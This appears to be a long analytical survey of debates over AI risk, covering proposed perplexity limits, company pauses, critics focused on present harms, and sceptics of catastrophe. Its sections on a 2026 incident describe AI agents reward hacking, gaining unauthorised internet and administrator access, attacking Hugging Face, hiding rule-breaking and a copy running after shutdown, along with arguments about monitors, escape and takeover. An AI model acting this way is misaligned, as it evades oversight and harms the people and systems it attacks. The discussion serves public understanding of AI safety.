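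OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. A model began producing important results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47 percent, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

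Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that they won't pass until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could discover a series of major improvements in training as soon as 2027.

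A limit on perplexity would have one clear advantage over the limits on computing power in MIRI's treaty and California's SB 1047. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation, and perplexity would reflect that improvement. But it would not reflect much of the improvement developers make after the initial training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. The gains came mostly from later training, including training in how to reason. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of those gains.

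Companies would also have trouble comparing scores. OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and other companies train on different data and divide text into different tokens. A shared test might solve part of this problem if companies could keep it out of their training data. Pachocki acknowledges these problems in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, so his proposal does not yet restrict any company.

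OpenAI gave something up by publishing the figures, because competitors can now see how far its base models have advanced. If other companies published theirs, an embedded evaluator could check the numbers, and governments would get early warning of an acceleration even without an agreed limit.

### Broken pledges and real pauses

Hinton has accused AI executives of putting money first. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering when Amodei called for a slower pace. A reputation for caution might attract investors. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Both the accusation and the reply could be true, since a company may accept some losses for safety but refuse those that would make it lose the race.

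The best evidence for Hinton's charge is that Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next model. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This follows directly from the argument that a company that stops alone gives others the lead. But it also makes Anthropic least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when every company is most tempted to cut corners. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but that condition is much harder to meet than inadequate safeguards on one model.

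Companies did pause some of their work that summer and autumn. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, Stan reports, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

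These pauses weaken the claim that competition keeps any company from stopping alone. OpenAI paused while competing with Anthropic, even though pausing set it back. But most of the pauses were short and followed incidents, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. Transformer objected to this last point in a headline saying that scrapping the new model looked like a good decision, but OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it.

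### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October Bengio appealed to researchers at the frontier companies, some of whom he had trained. He wrote that if they truly prioritised safety, it was time to leave. He granted that they have more information and resources than outsiders and said he was not judging those who stay. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship.

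Jacob Coxon had already left Anthropic in September, before his equity vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would continue and so tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, had resigned in 2024 because he thought safety had come second to new products. He then joined Anthropic, which suggests he objected more to how OpenAI was building AI than to building it at all.

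One objection to Bengio is that less careful people would take over the work, and companies might lose the employees most likely to report a danger or insist on a delay. Bengio also has an interest in the matter, since he wants some of these employees to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that people can control. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Even a safe design from LawZero would reduce the danger only if the leading companies adopted it or governments required it, and sympathetic employees inside those companies might help get it adopted.

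Bengio signed the September paper alongside Pachocki and Clark, so he agrees with some of the people who stay at the companies about the danger and much of the remedy. But he rejects their belief that more good work there will bring about that remedy in time. The effect of leaving probably depends on how many people go. A company can replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace several hundred signers of the July letter, especially if they all said publicly why they were leaving.

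## The case for putting present harms first

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell studied harm that AI was already doing when they co-led Google's ethical AI team, and they still think governments should deal with that harm first. Gebru left Google in 2020 after she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Time, she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later.

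Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The "parrots" are language models, which the paper describes as stringing words together by probability without understanding them. It warns that these models reproduce the prejudices in their training data and that people mistake fluent text for the work of a mind.

Other researchers make a similar case. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, test commercial systems for bias. The sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues that AI extends the surveillance that the largest technology companies built their businesses on.

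The argument for putting present harms first is mostly about evidence and responsibility, and it relies on several ways in which these harms differ from extinction. Researchers have measured present harms, so legislators don't have to rely on forecasts. The victims can complain, testify or sue. Particular companies and agencies built or used the systems, and laws on discrimination, fraud and product safety already apply to many of them.

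This makes present harms easier to act on, but not worse. In Duran's (2026) interview *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Gebru rejects that claim about AI because she sees no evidence that anyone is building a "machine god".

### The reply to the pause letter

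The 2023 pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors objected to the letter in a statement on 31 March. The statement was published by DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these requests.

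According to the reply, the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This is an overstatement, because the letter did ask for audits, liability and watermarks. It is fairer to say that the signatories treated these as secondary. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

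The authors asked for regulation instead of a pause. Companies would have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and document and disclose their training data and model designs. They would be accountable for their products' outputs, and the law would protect workers from exploitation. The authors also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants under automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had copied, and workers traumatised by filtering violent material.

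These duties would apply equally to weak and strong models, so nobody has to predict how capable AI will become. The authors were not defending the AI industry, since they described the race to build larger models as a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change.

They also complained that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, an argument known as the distraction hypothesis. They objected to describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility then seems to pass from the builders to the machine. Gebru had told The Markup that such language lets companies give up their duty to build safe systems.

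### Two older cases

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, is the best-known measurement of bias in AI. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and used them to test programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. Each program misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft's misclassified 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women and IBM's 34.7 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru reported each group separately because an overall figure, such as Microsoft's 93.7 percent accuracy, can conceal these differences.

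The study tested how well programs guess people's gender, not how well they identify people, so it didn't measure how often the police would arrest the wrong person. But such arrests have happened, as in 2020, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face recognition program wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

Errors of this kind often come from the training data. In El Español's *Margaret Mitchell* (2025), Mitchell describes showing an early captioning system pictures of an explosion that had injured more than 40 people. The system called it "awesome" and "a great view". It had learned from captions on the photo site Flickr, where people mostly post happy pictures.

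The damage was much greater in the Netherlands, where the tax authority began using software in 2013 to pick out risky applications for childcare benefits. One of the risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over a missing signature, and ordered many to repay everything they had received. Families went into debt and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and that December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

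The software was only part of the cause. Dutch law and the courts' reading of it allowed officials to reclaim the whole benefit after a small mistake, and officials sent the demands. Critics like Gebru see this as a reason to hold institutions responsible rather than the algorithm. The case also shows how slowly existing law can work, since the fine came eight years after the tax authority introduced the software.

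Neither case involved an especially capable system. Raji and three co-authors argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that many harms occur because a product doesn't do what its seller claims. Rules that apply only to frontier models would not cover most of these products.

### Harms in 2025 and 2026

Newer AI systems have made some old abuses much easier. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but it can hardly explain a more than 260-fold increase.

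Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Musk's chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes pictures of people in swimwear and doesn't separate out images of real people who had not consented. But Grok was a mainstream product from an identifiable company, and British and European regulators opened investigations under existing laws.

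Evidence about chatbots and minors is harder to interpret. In a survey published in December 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people of all ages, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure can't show whether ChatGPT made any of them worse, since they may already have been in distress when they turned to it.

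Individual cases offer more detail about what a company knew. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents claim in a lawsuit that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits from several other families.

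The evidence on jobs is the least certain. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported from American payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. AI may well be the cause, because it can do many of the routine tasks that employers give to beginners. But technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen. Even if AI is to blame, nobody can say which company is responsible for a particular graduate missing out on a job that was never advertised.

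The claim that named companies harm identifiable people therefore fits abusive images and wrongful arrests very well but a shrinking job market poorly, and lawsuits would do little for the graduates.

### How the accountability measures would work

Developers would disclose details of their training data in standard documents. In 2018 Gebru proposed "datasheets", modelled on the ones supplied with electronic components, to record where a dataset came from, whom it represents and what it is unsuitable for. Mitchell and colleagues followed with "model cards", which report how well a model performs for different groups. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool could then see that its maker had barely tested it on Black women.

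Nobody can describe trillions of words from the internet in detail by hand. *Stochastic Parrots* therefore advised developers to collect only as much data as they could document. Following this advice would rule out most of today's leading models.

Labels on synthetic media can be a hidden watermark in an image or a signed record of how it was made, which websites could read and display. They would help people recognise a faked speech, but would do much less for a woman in a fake nude image, who is humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake. To prevent that harm, companies have to stop their products from making such images and remove the ones that users post.

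Audits have some of the best evidence behind them. In 2019 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17 percent. They also tested Amazon, which the first study had left out, and found an error rate of 31 percent. Public criticism probably led the named companies to improve, although they might have done so anyway.

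The auditors didn't need inside access for this, because anyone could buy the programs. A system that a welfare office uses in private is much harder to examine, and an auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Raji and other colleagues have since called for legally protected access for outside auditors, an independent board to oversee them and a national system for reporting harms.

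Under liability rules, a victim could make the developer pay without proving intent to harm. The plaintiff might argue that a chatbot was defectively designed, like a car with bad brakes. In May 2025 an American judge allowed claims of this kind to proceed against Character.AI and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

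Regulators can often act under existing laws instead of waiting for new ones. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC acted under a law that forbids unfair business practices and has no provisions on AI. But an agency needs staff, evidence and political support to enforce such a law.

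Worker protection covers people who make AI as well as people it might replace. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them, which meant that building a guardrail for users had harmed the workers involved. Minimum standards for pay and psychological care would have to apply throughout a company's supply chain, or the company could move the work elsewhere. Workers can also win protections by contract. After the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023, studios agreed not to force writers to use AI.

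Privacy is another concern. In The Indian Express' *‘Ethics precedes regulation’*, Mitchell recommends encryption that even the company providing a service can't break, and cites Whittaker's defence of it at Signal. This encryption stops the company from reading users' messages, and so from misusing them or handing them over.

### Criticism from the Global South

People in poorer countries may have little influence over these rules. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that even the choice of a "worst case" depends on culture. Western developers tend to picture a machine more intelligent than they are. Someone reasoning from Ubuntu, an African tradition that understands people through their relations with others, may think of intelligence differently and so fear different things.

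Gwagwa and Mollema also think the familiar list of present harms, such as bias and misinformation, leaves out two problems. The first is cultural imposition, in which countries have to live with technology and rules designed elsewhere. For example, chatbots with a gendered persona could bring foreign expectations of women into African communities, much as colonial rule weakened women's existing rights. The second is hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a society lacks or dismisses the concepts a group needs to make sense of its own experience.

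This criticism applies to audits as well as treaties. An American auditor may check a hiring system for racial bias but not think to check for caste bias. Mitchell has noticed a related failure: models trained mostly on American English work poorly for Indian users.

To correct this, Gwagwa and Mollema want countries to agree through the UN on which benefits and harms matter most, and then on how to coordinate and set standards. Small countries could bargain as a group with the great powers and large companies. Gwagwa and Mollema leave the detailed policies to others, and it is unclear how far the UN could overcome the imbalance of power they describe. *Stochastic Parrots* demands that those affected have a say, and the UN proposal at least gives that demand a place in international negotiations.

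### Whether accountability would come too late

The strongest objection to this approach is that it relies on lessons from past harm. A lawsuit requires a victim, and auditors mostly test for failures that somebody has seen before. A bank can correct a biased lending program, but an autonomous system might do something irreversible.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She doubts the next warning will be as clear, because later groups of agents could conceal their activity better and companies could cover up their failures.

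Some of the critics had proposed rules for autonomous systems before the attack, and their arguments did not depend on superintelligence. In February 2025 Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face published a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits. They reasoned that the risk to people grows with each decision handed to the system. A few weeks later Whittaker warned that an agent that could book concert tickets and tell your friends about them would need access to your browser, credit card, calendar and messages.

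In 2023, the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, also joined two other groups in proposing that companies prove at every stage, including before release, that their systems are not harmful. This proposal is close to the safety case that Bengio and Hinton want. It answers the objection better than liability alone, which a company might treat as a cost of doing business.

General laws can also cover failures that lawmakers didn't foresee. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants cyberattacks by AI agents to stay illegal and the agents' makers to be accountable, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). But American law on computer intrusion generally requires intent. If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, OpenAI can say that it didn't intend the attack.

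### What the critics said after the 2026 incidents

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) want investigators to examine what managers did first, and then why the agents behaved as they did. Two of the writers were chief technologists at American consumer protection agencies. The paper describes the attack as a conventional failure of safeguards, and its chronology makes a strong case for negligence.

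On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on a message board and gaining internet access it was not allowed to have, but did not shut it down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert showed that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal tool. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the test on 7 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

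OpenAI therefore had several chances to prevent the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also claim there is no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control the agents. That is harder to accept, because OpenAI stopped training and running the models on 25 July but found a copy still running on 29 July. Perhaps it kept poor records, but a company that doesn't know what it is running has already lost some control. The alerts also helped only because the monitoring worked, and Cotra fears agents that avoid monitoring.

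The FTC, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating. Their inquiries will be a good test of whether existing law can deal with new failures, although any penalty will come after the damage.

Other critics objected to how people described the attack. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. OpenAI itself attributed the attack to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, along with extreme persistence and unauthorised communication.

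Writers can avoid Patel's language without denying that the agents acted on their own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue a goal with some independence but has no human motives or moral responsibility. If the agents are described this way, OpenAI is responsible for what they did, and engineers still have to find out why they did it.

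Gebru and Bender did not change their minds. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve everything tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent. She considers this story a fiction that helps companies sell their products. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports her complaint that the news treats people in the industry as the experts and puts their critics in a "sceptics box".

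Gebru told Duran that the companies were amplifying the fear as they prepared to sell shares to the public and sought defence contracts. She interprets it as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't. Whatever the executives' motives, the attack was real, and Hugging Face had to defend itself.

Her worry about how governments will respond is more persuasive. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports her view that politicians now move from a company's announcement to a bill so fast that they write bad laws. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she also told CNN that treating AI mainly as a national security issue does not help society, because it can take decisions out of public debate. Nearly everything the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from two reports,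 a blog post and a conference talk, all of which officials could have kept secret on security grounds.

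## The case that fears of catastrophe are overstated

Gebru and Bender object to talk of extinction partly because it suits the companies that build AI. Other well-known researchers object because they don't believe the forecasts, for different reasons. Yann LeCun thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think even very capable AI would change the world slowly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, shares many of LeCun's technical doubts but wants far stricter regulation.

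### LeCun's doubts about language models

In 2023 LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually overtake people, according to BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity*. But he doubts that language models will do it. In 2024 he said developers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before they worried about controlling superintelligence. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan. LeCun thought the leading AI models had none of these, according to *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*.

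One of his technical arguments is that a language model's errors compound. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts.

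Newer models can often find and correct their mistakes, so the assumption that they never recover from them is now doubtful. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the result stands, errors don't have to ruin a very long chain of reasoning. LeCun could fairly reply that few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a reliable checker.

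LeCun wants to build AI around world models, which predict what will happen in physical surroundings. De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun left Meta after twelve years and founded a company, AMI Labs, to do this. LeCun therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that language models are a dead end, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the idea that they are not.

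He also calls the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a computer with human ambitions, but the usual argument for loss of control doesn't depend on ambition. It holds that a machine given a task would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish the task while off.

LeCun likes to compare AI to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. Jets later became extremely reliable, partly because engineers could study crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and traced the failure to metal fatigue. The comparison therefore holds only if AI's early failures are small enough for people to survive and learn from, as they have been so far.

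### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which Narayanan and Kapoor call normal technologies even though both transformed society. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies.

Their forecast depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. In an interview with O'Reilly, *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, Narayanan describes four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, early users discover what the products are good for, and then whole industries and sometimes laws adapt. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives the example of a new language model, which changes legal work only after someone builds a research tool with it and persuades law firms to buy the tool. Factories likewise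 gained little from replacing steam engines with electric ones until they reorganised production around many small motors.

Narayanan expects AI's large effects to take decades. But in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he says "we're not AI skeptics" and calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and research.

His theory explains the benefits of AI better than its dangers. A hospital has to test a tool before trusting it, but a criminal can try one immediately and lose little if it fails. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the product stage had begun. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products, as the share of Anthropic's code written by AI suggests. If AI speeds up AI research, the adoption rate that matters is that of those few companies, not of law firms.

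In an August 2026 piece listed in *At a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI agents can't yet carry out open-ended AI research. Their argument rests on two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and the outcome could change with the next generation of models.

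Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. People forecasting an AI takeover have neither past cases nor a tested theory of how one would happen. This is a strong objection to treating 10 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

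Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, made a related complaint in MIT Technology Review's *Meta’s AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk* (2023). People normally weigh a risk by multiplying its probability by the harm it would cause. If they treat the harm of extinction as infinite, even a tiny probability outweighs every other problem. Pineau thought this made rational discussion impossible. MIRI's comparison with nuclear power avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on treating the harm as infinite.

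### Melanie Mitchell, Ng and Marcus

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she says she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong.

But a system could understand a value without acting on it, as people often do. OpenAI's agents broke rules they had been given and then tried to hide it. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it suggests more capable systems won't automatically behave better.

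In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he thought the future too uncertain for such concerns to be useful and preferred to work on immediate, clearly defined problems. The paper quotes a reply, originally Russell's, that the world is already spending heavily on ever more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

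Marcus thinks AI is dangerous partly because it is unreliable. A system that makes basic mistakes can still do great damage if people connect it to a power grid or believe whatever it writes. He signed the 2023 pause letter even though he doubted language models would soon match human intelligence. The break-ins of 2026 fit this view fairly well, since they required hacking skill but not superintelligence.

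### The argument from human weakness

Some sceptics say that people are the real danger, because they design AI carelessly, trust it too much, misuse it or regulate it badly. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from statements in the press, so no single sceptic necessarily accepts every step:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human weakness.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant weaknesses.
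3. People already have other good reasons to reduce those weaknesses.
4. There is therefore little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The first step fits the Hugging Face attack very well, because OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the test continue. But Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it holds in every case. Several groups of researchers could each do careful work that becomes dangerous only when someone combines it. A sceptic could answer that failing to foresee this is also a human weakness, but by that standard every accident with any technology comes from human weakness, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

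The second step assumes that people can improve enough. Leading experts disagree so much about AI that some must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt that people can reliably recognise the danger. The third step is hard to dispute, because careless design and malicious use already cause harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three are true. Knowing which weaknesses matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen. A company that had never considered whether its agents might cooperate to escape a test would be unlikely to watch for it. The argument is a good reason to fix ordinary management failures, but not to stop studying extreme ones.

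Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Readers may therefore want to check that the paper reconstructs the sceptics' case fairly, though whether the objections are sound doesn't depend on who made them.

### Whether people could intervene in time

Another argument is that even if someone could build a dangerous superintelligence, people would have many chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and three other researchers argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive.

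Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument like this:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people would decide whether to build it, hand over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and leave it switched on.
3. People could intervene at any checkpoint.
4. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

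How much protection several checkpoints add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of stopping a dangerous system at each of five checkpoints. If those chances are independent, the system passes all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. But the checkpoints could all fail for the same reason. If there is a 5 percent chance that the system can hide its intentions from everyone throughout, the risk is at least 5 percent however many checkpoints there are.

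Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists would offer little protection. It might copy itself to other computers, hack into weapons systems or become so embedded in the power grid that people couldn't switch it off without great disruption. This reply partly assumes what the sceptics dispute, that the system would have the ability to get past each obstacle. A real system would still need chips and electricity. But even OpenAI failed to notice a running copy of one of its models for four days in July 2026.

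Deciding not to build the system looks like a better point at which to intervene, but people would have to recognise the danger beforehand and agree to stop. New models often have abilities their developers didn't predict. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that no laboratory joined the 2023 pause, though the company pauses of 2026 are better evidence for the sceptics.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn off the computers. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

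### Regulatory capture

LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than extinction, De Agostini reports. He fears that warnings of catastrophe will persuade politicians to regulate AI models themselves, through audits, licences and safety cases. Much of the cost would be the same for small and large companies. A $5 million bill is 0.025 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 25 percent for one earning $20 million. Developers of open models would also be responsible for copies they can't recall. If small companies and open developers gave up, a few large companies would control the technology.

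LeCun calls this kind of control the biggest danger from AI "because it will mediate all of our information diet", according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. If most people got their news through a few AI assistants, the owners of those assistants could influence what they believed. In 2023 he accused OpenAI of taking the lead and then trying to "slam the door" behind it, according to MIT Technology Review. Ng made a similar accusation that year. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which makes it hard to explain his warnings as an attempt to protect the company.

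If the argument is right, large AI companies should be asking for strict rules. Anthropic comes closest. It endorsed California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so legislators can spare small companies much of the burden by exempting them.

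Other large companies mostly fought such rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws, and later urged California to accept federal or European commitments instead of its own requirements. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety bill. People who expected strict rules to protect their companies would be unlikely to spend so much to prevent them.

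Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, which fits the events of 2026 better. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that in September six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Zvi's *AI #191* describes it as similar to a proposal called the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Fewer rules on models, which LeCun prefers, would do nothing to prevent this kind of capture.

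LeCun's concern about open models is harder to answer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks. When a US senator responded by calling for regulation, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" and who aimed to regulate open models out of existence. Many start-ups and universities depend on open models released by large developers, and an exemption for small companies would not protect those models.

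### What the sceptics propose instead

- **LeCun** wants many organisations to develop AI openly, so that people can choose between assistants with different values. He would also build guardrails into the AI itself. It would choose actions by predicting their results and rejecting any that broke limits fixed by its designers. The designers would still have to state those limits correctly, which is the problem King Midas had.
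- **Ng** wants rules on applications, as he did when he opposed SB 1047. Lawfare replies that aviation has rules for new aircraft as well as for pilots, maintenance and landing, so governments don't have to choose between regulating a technology and regulating its use.
- **Narayanan and Kapoor** want resilience, which means making society better able to prevent and withstand damage without restricting who can have AI. Defenders would use AI to find and fix software flaws, for example, and companies would give agents only the permissions they need.
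- **Melanie Mitchell** wants researchers to test what AI systems understand as carefully as psychologists test infants and animals, instead of relying on exam scores.
- **Marcus** told the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should review AI systems before their wide release, much as regulators review medicines. This puts him closer to Hinton and Bengio on policy than to LeCun.

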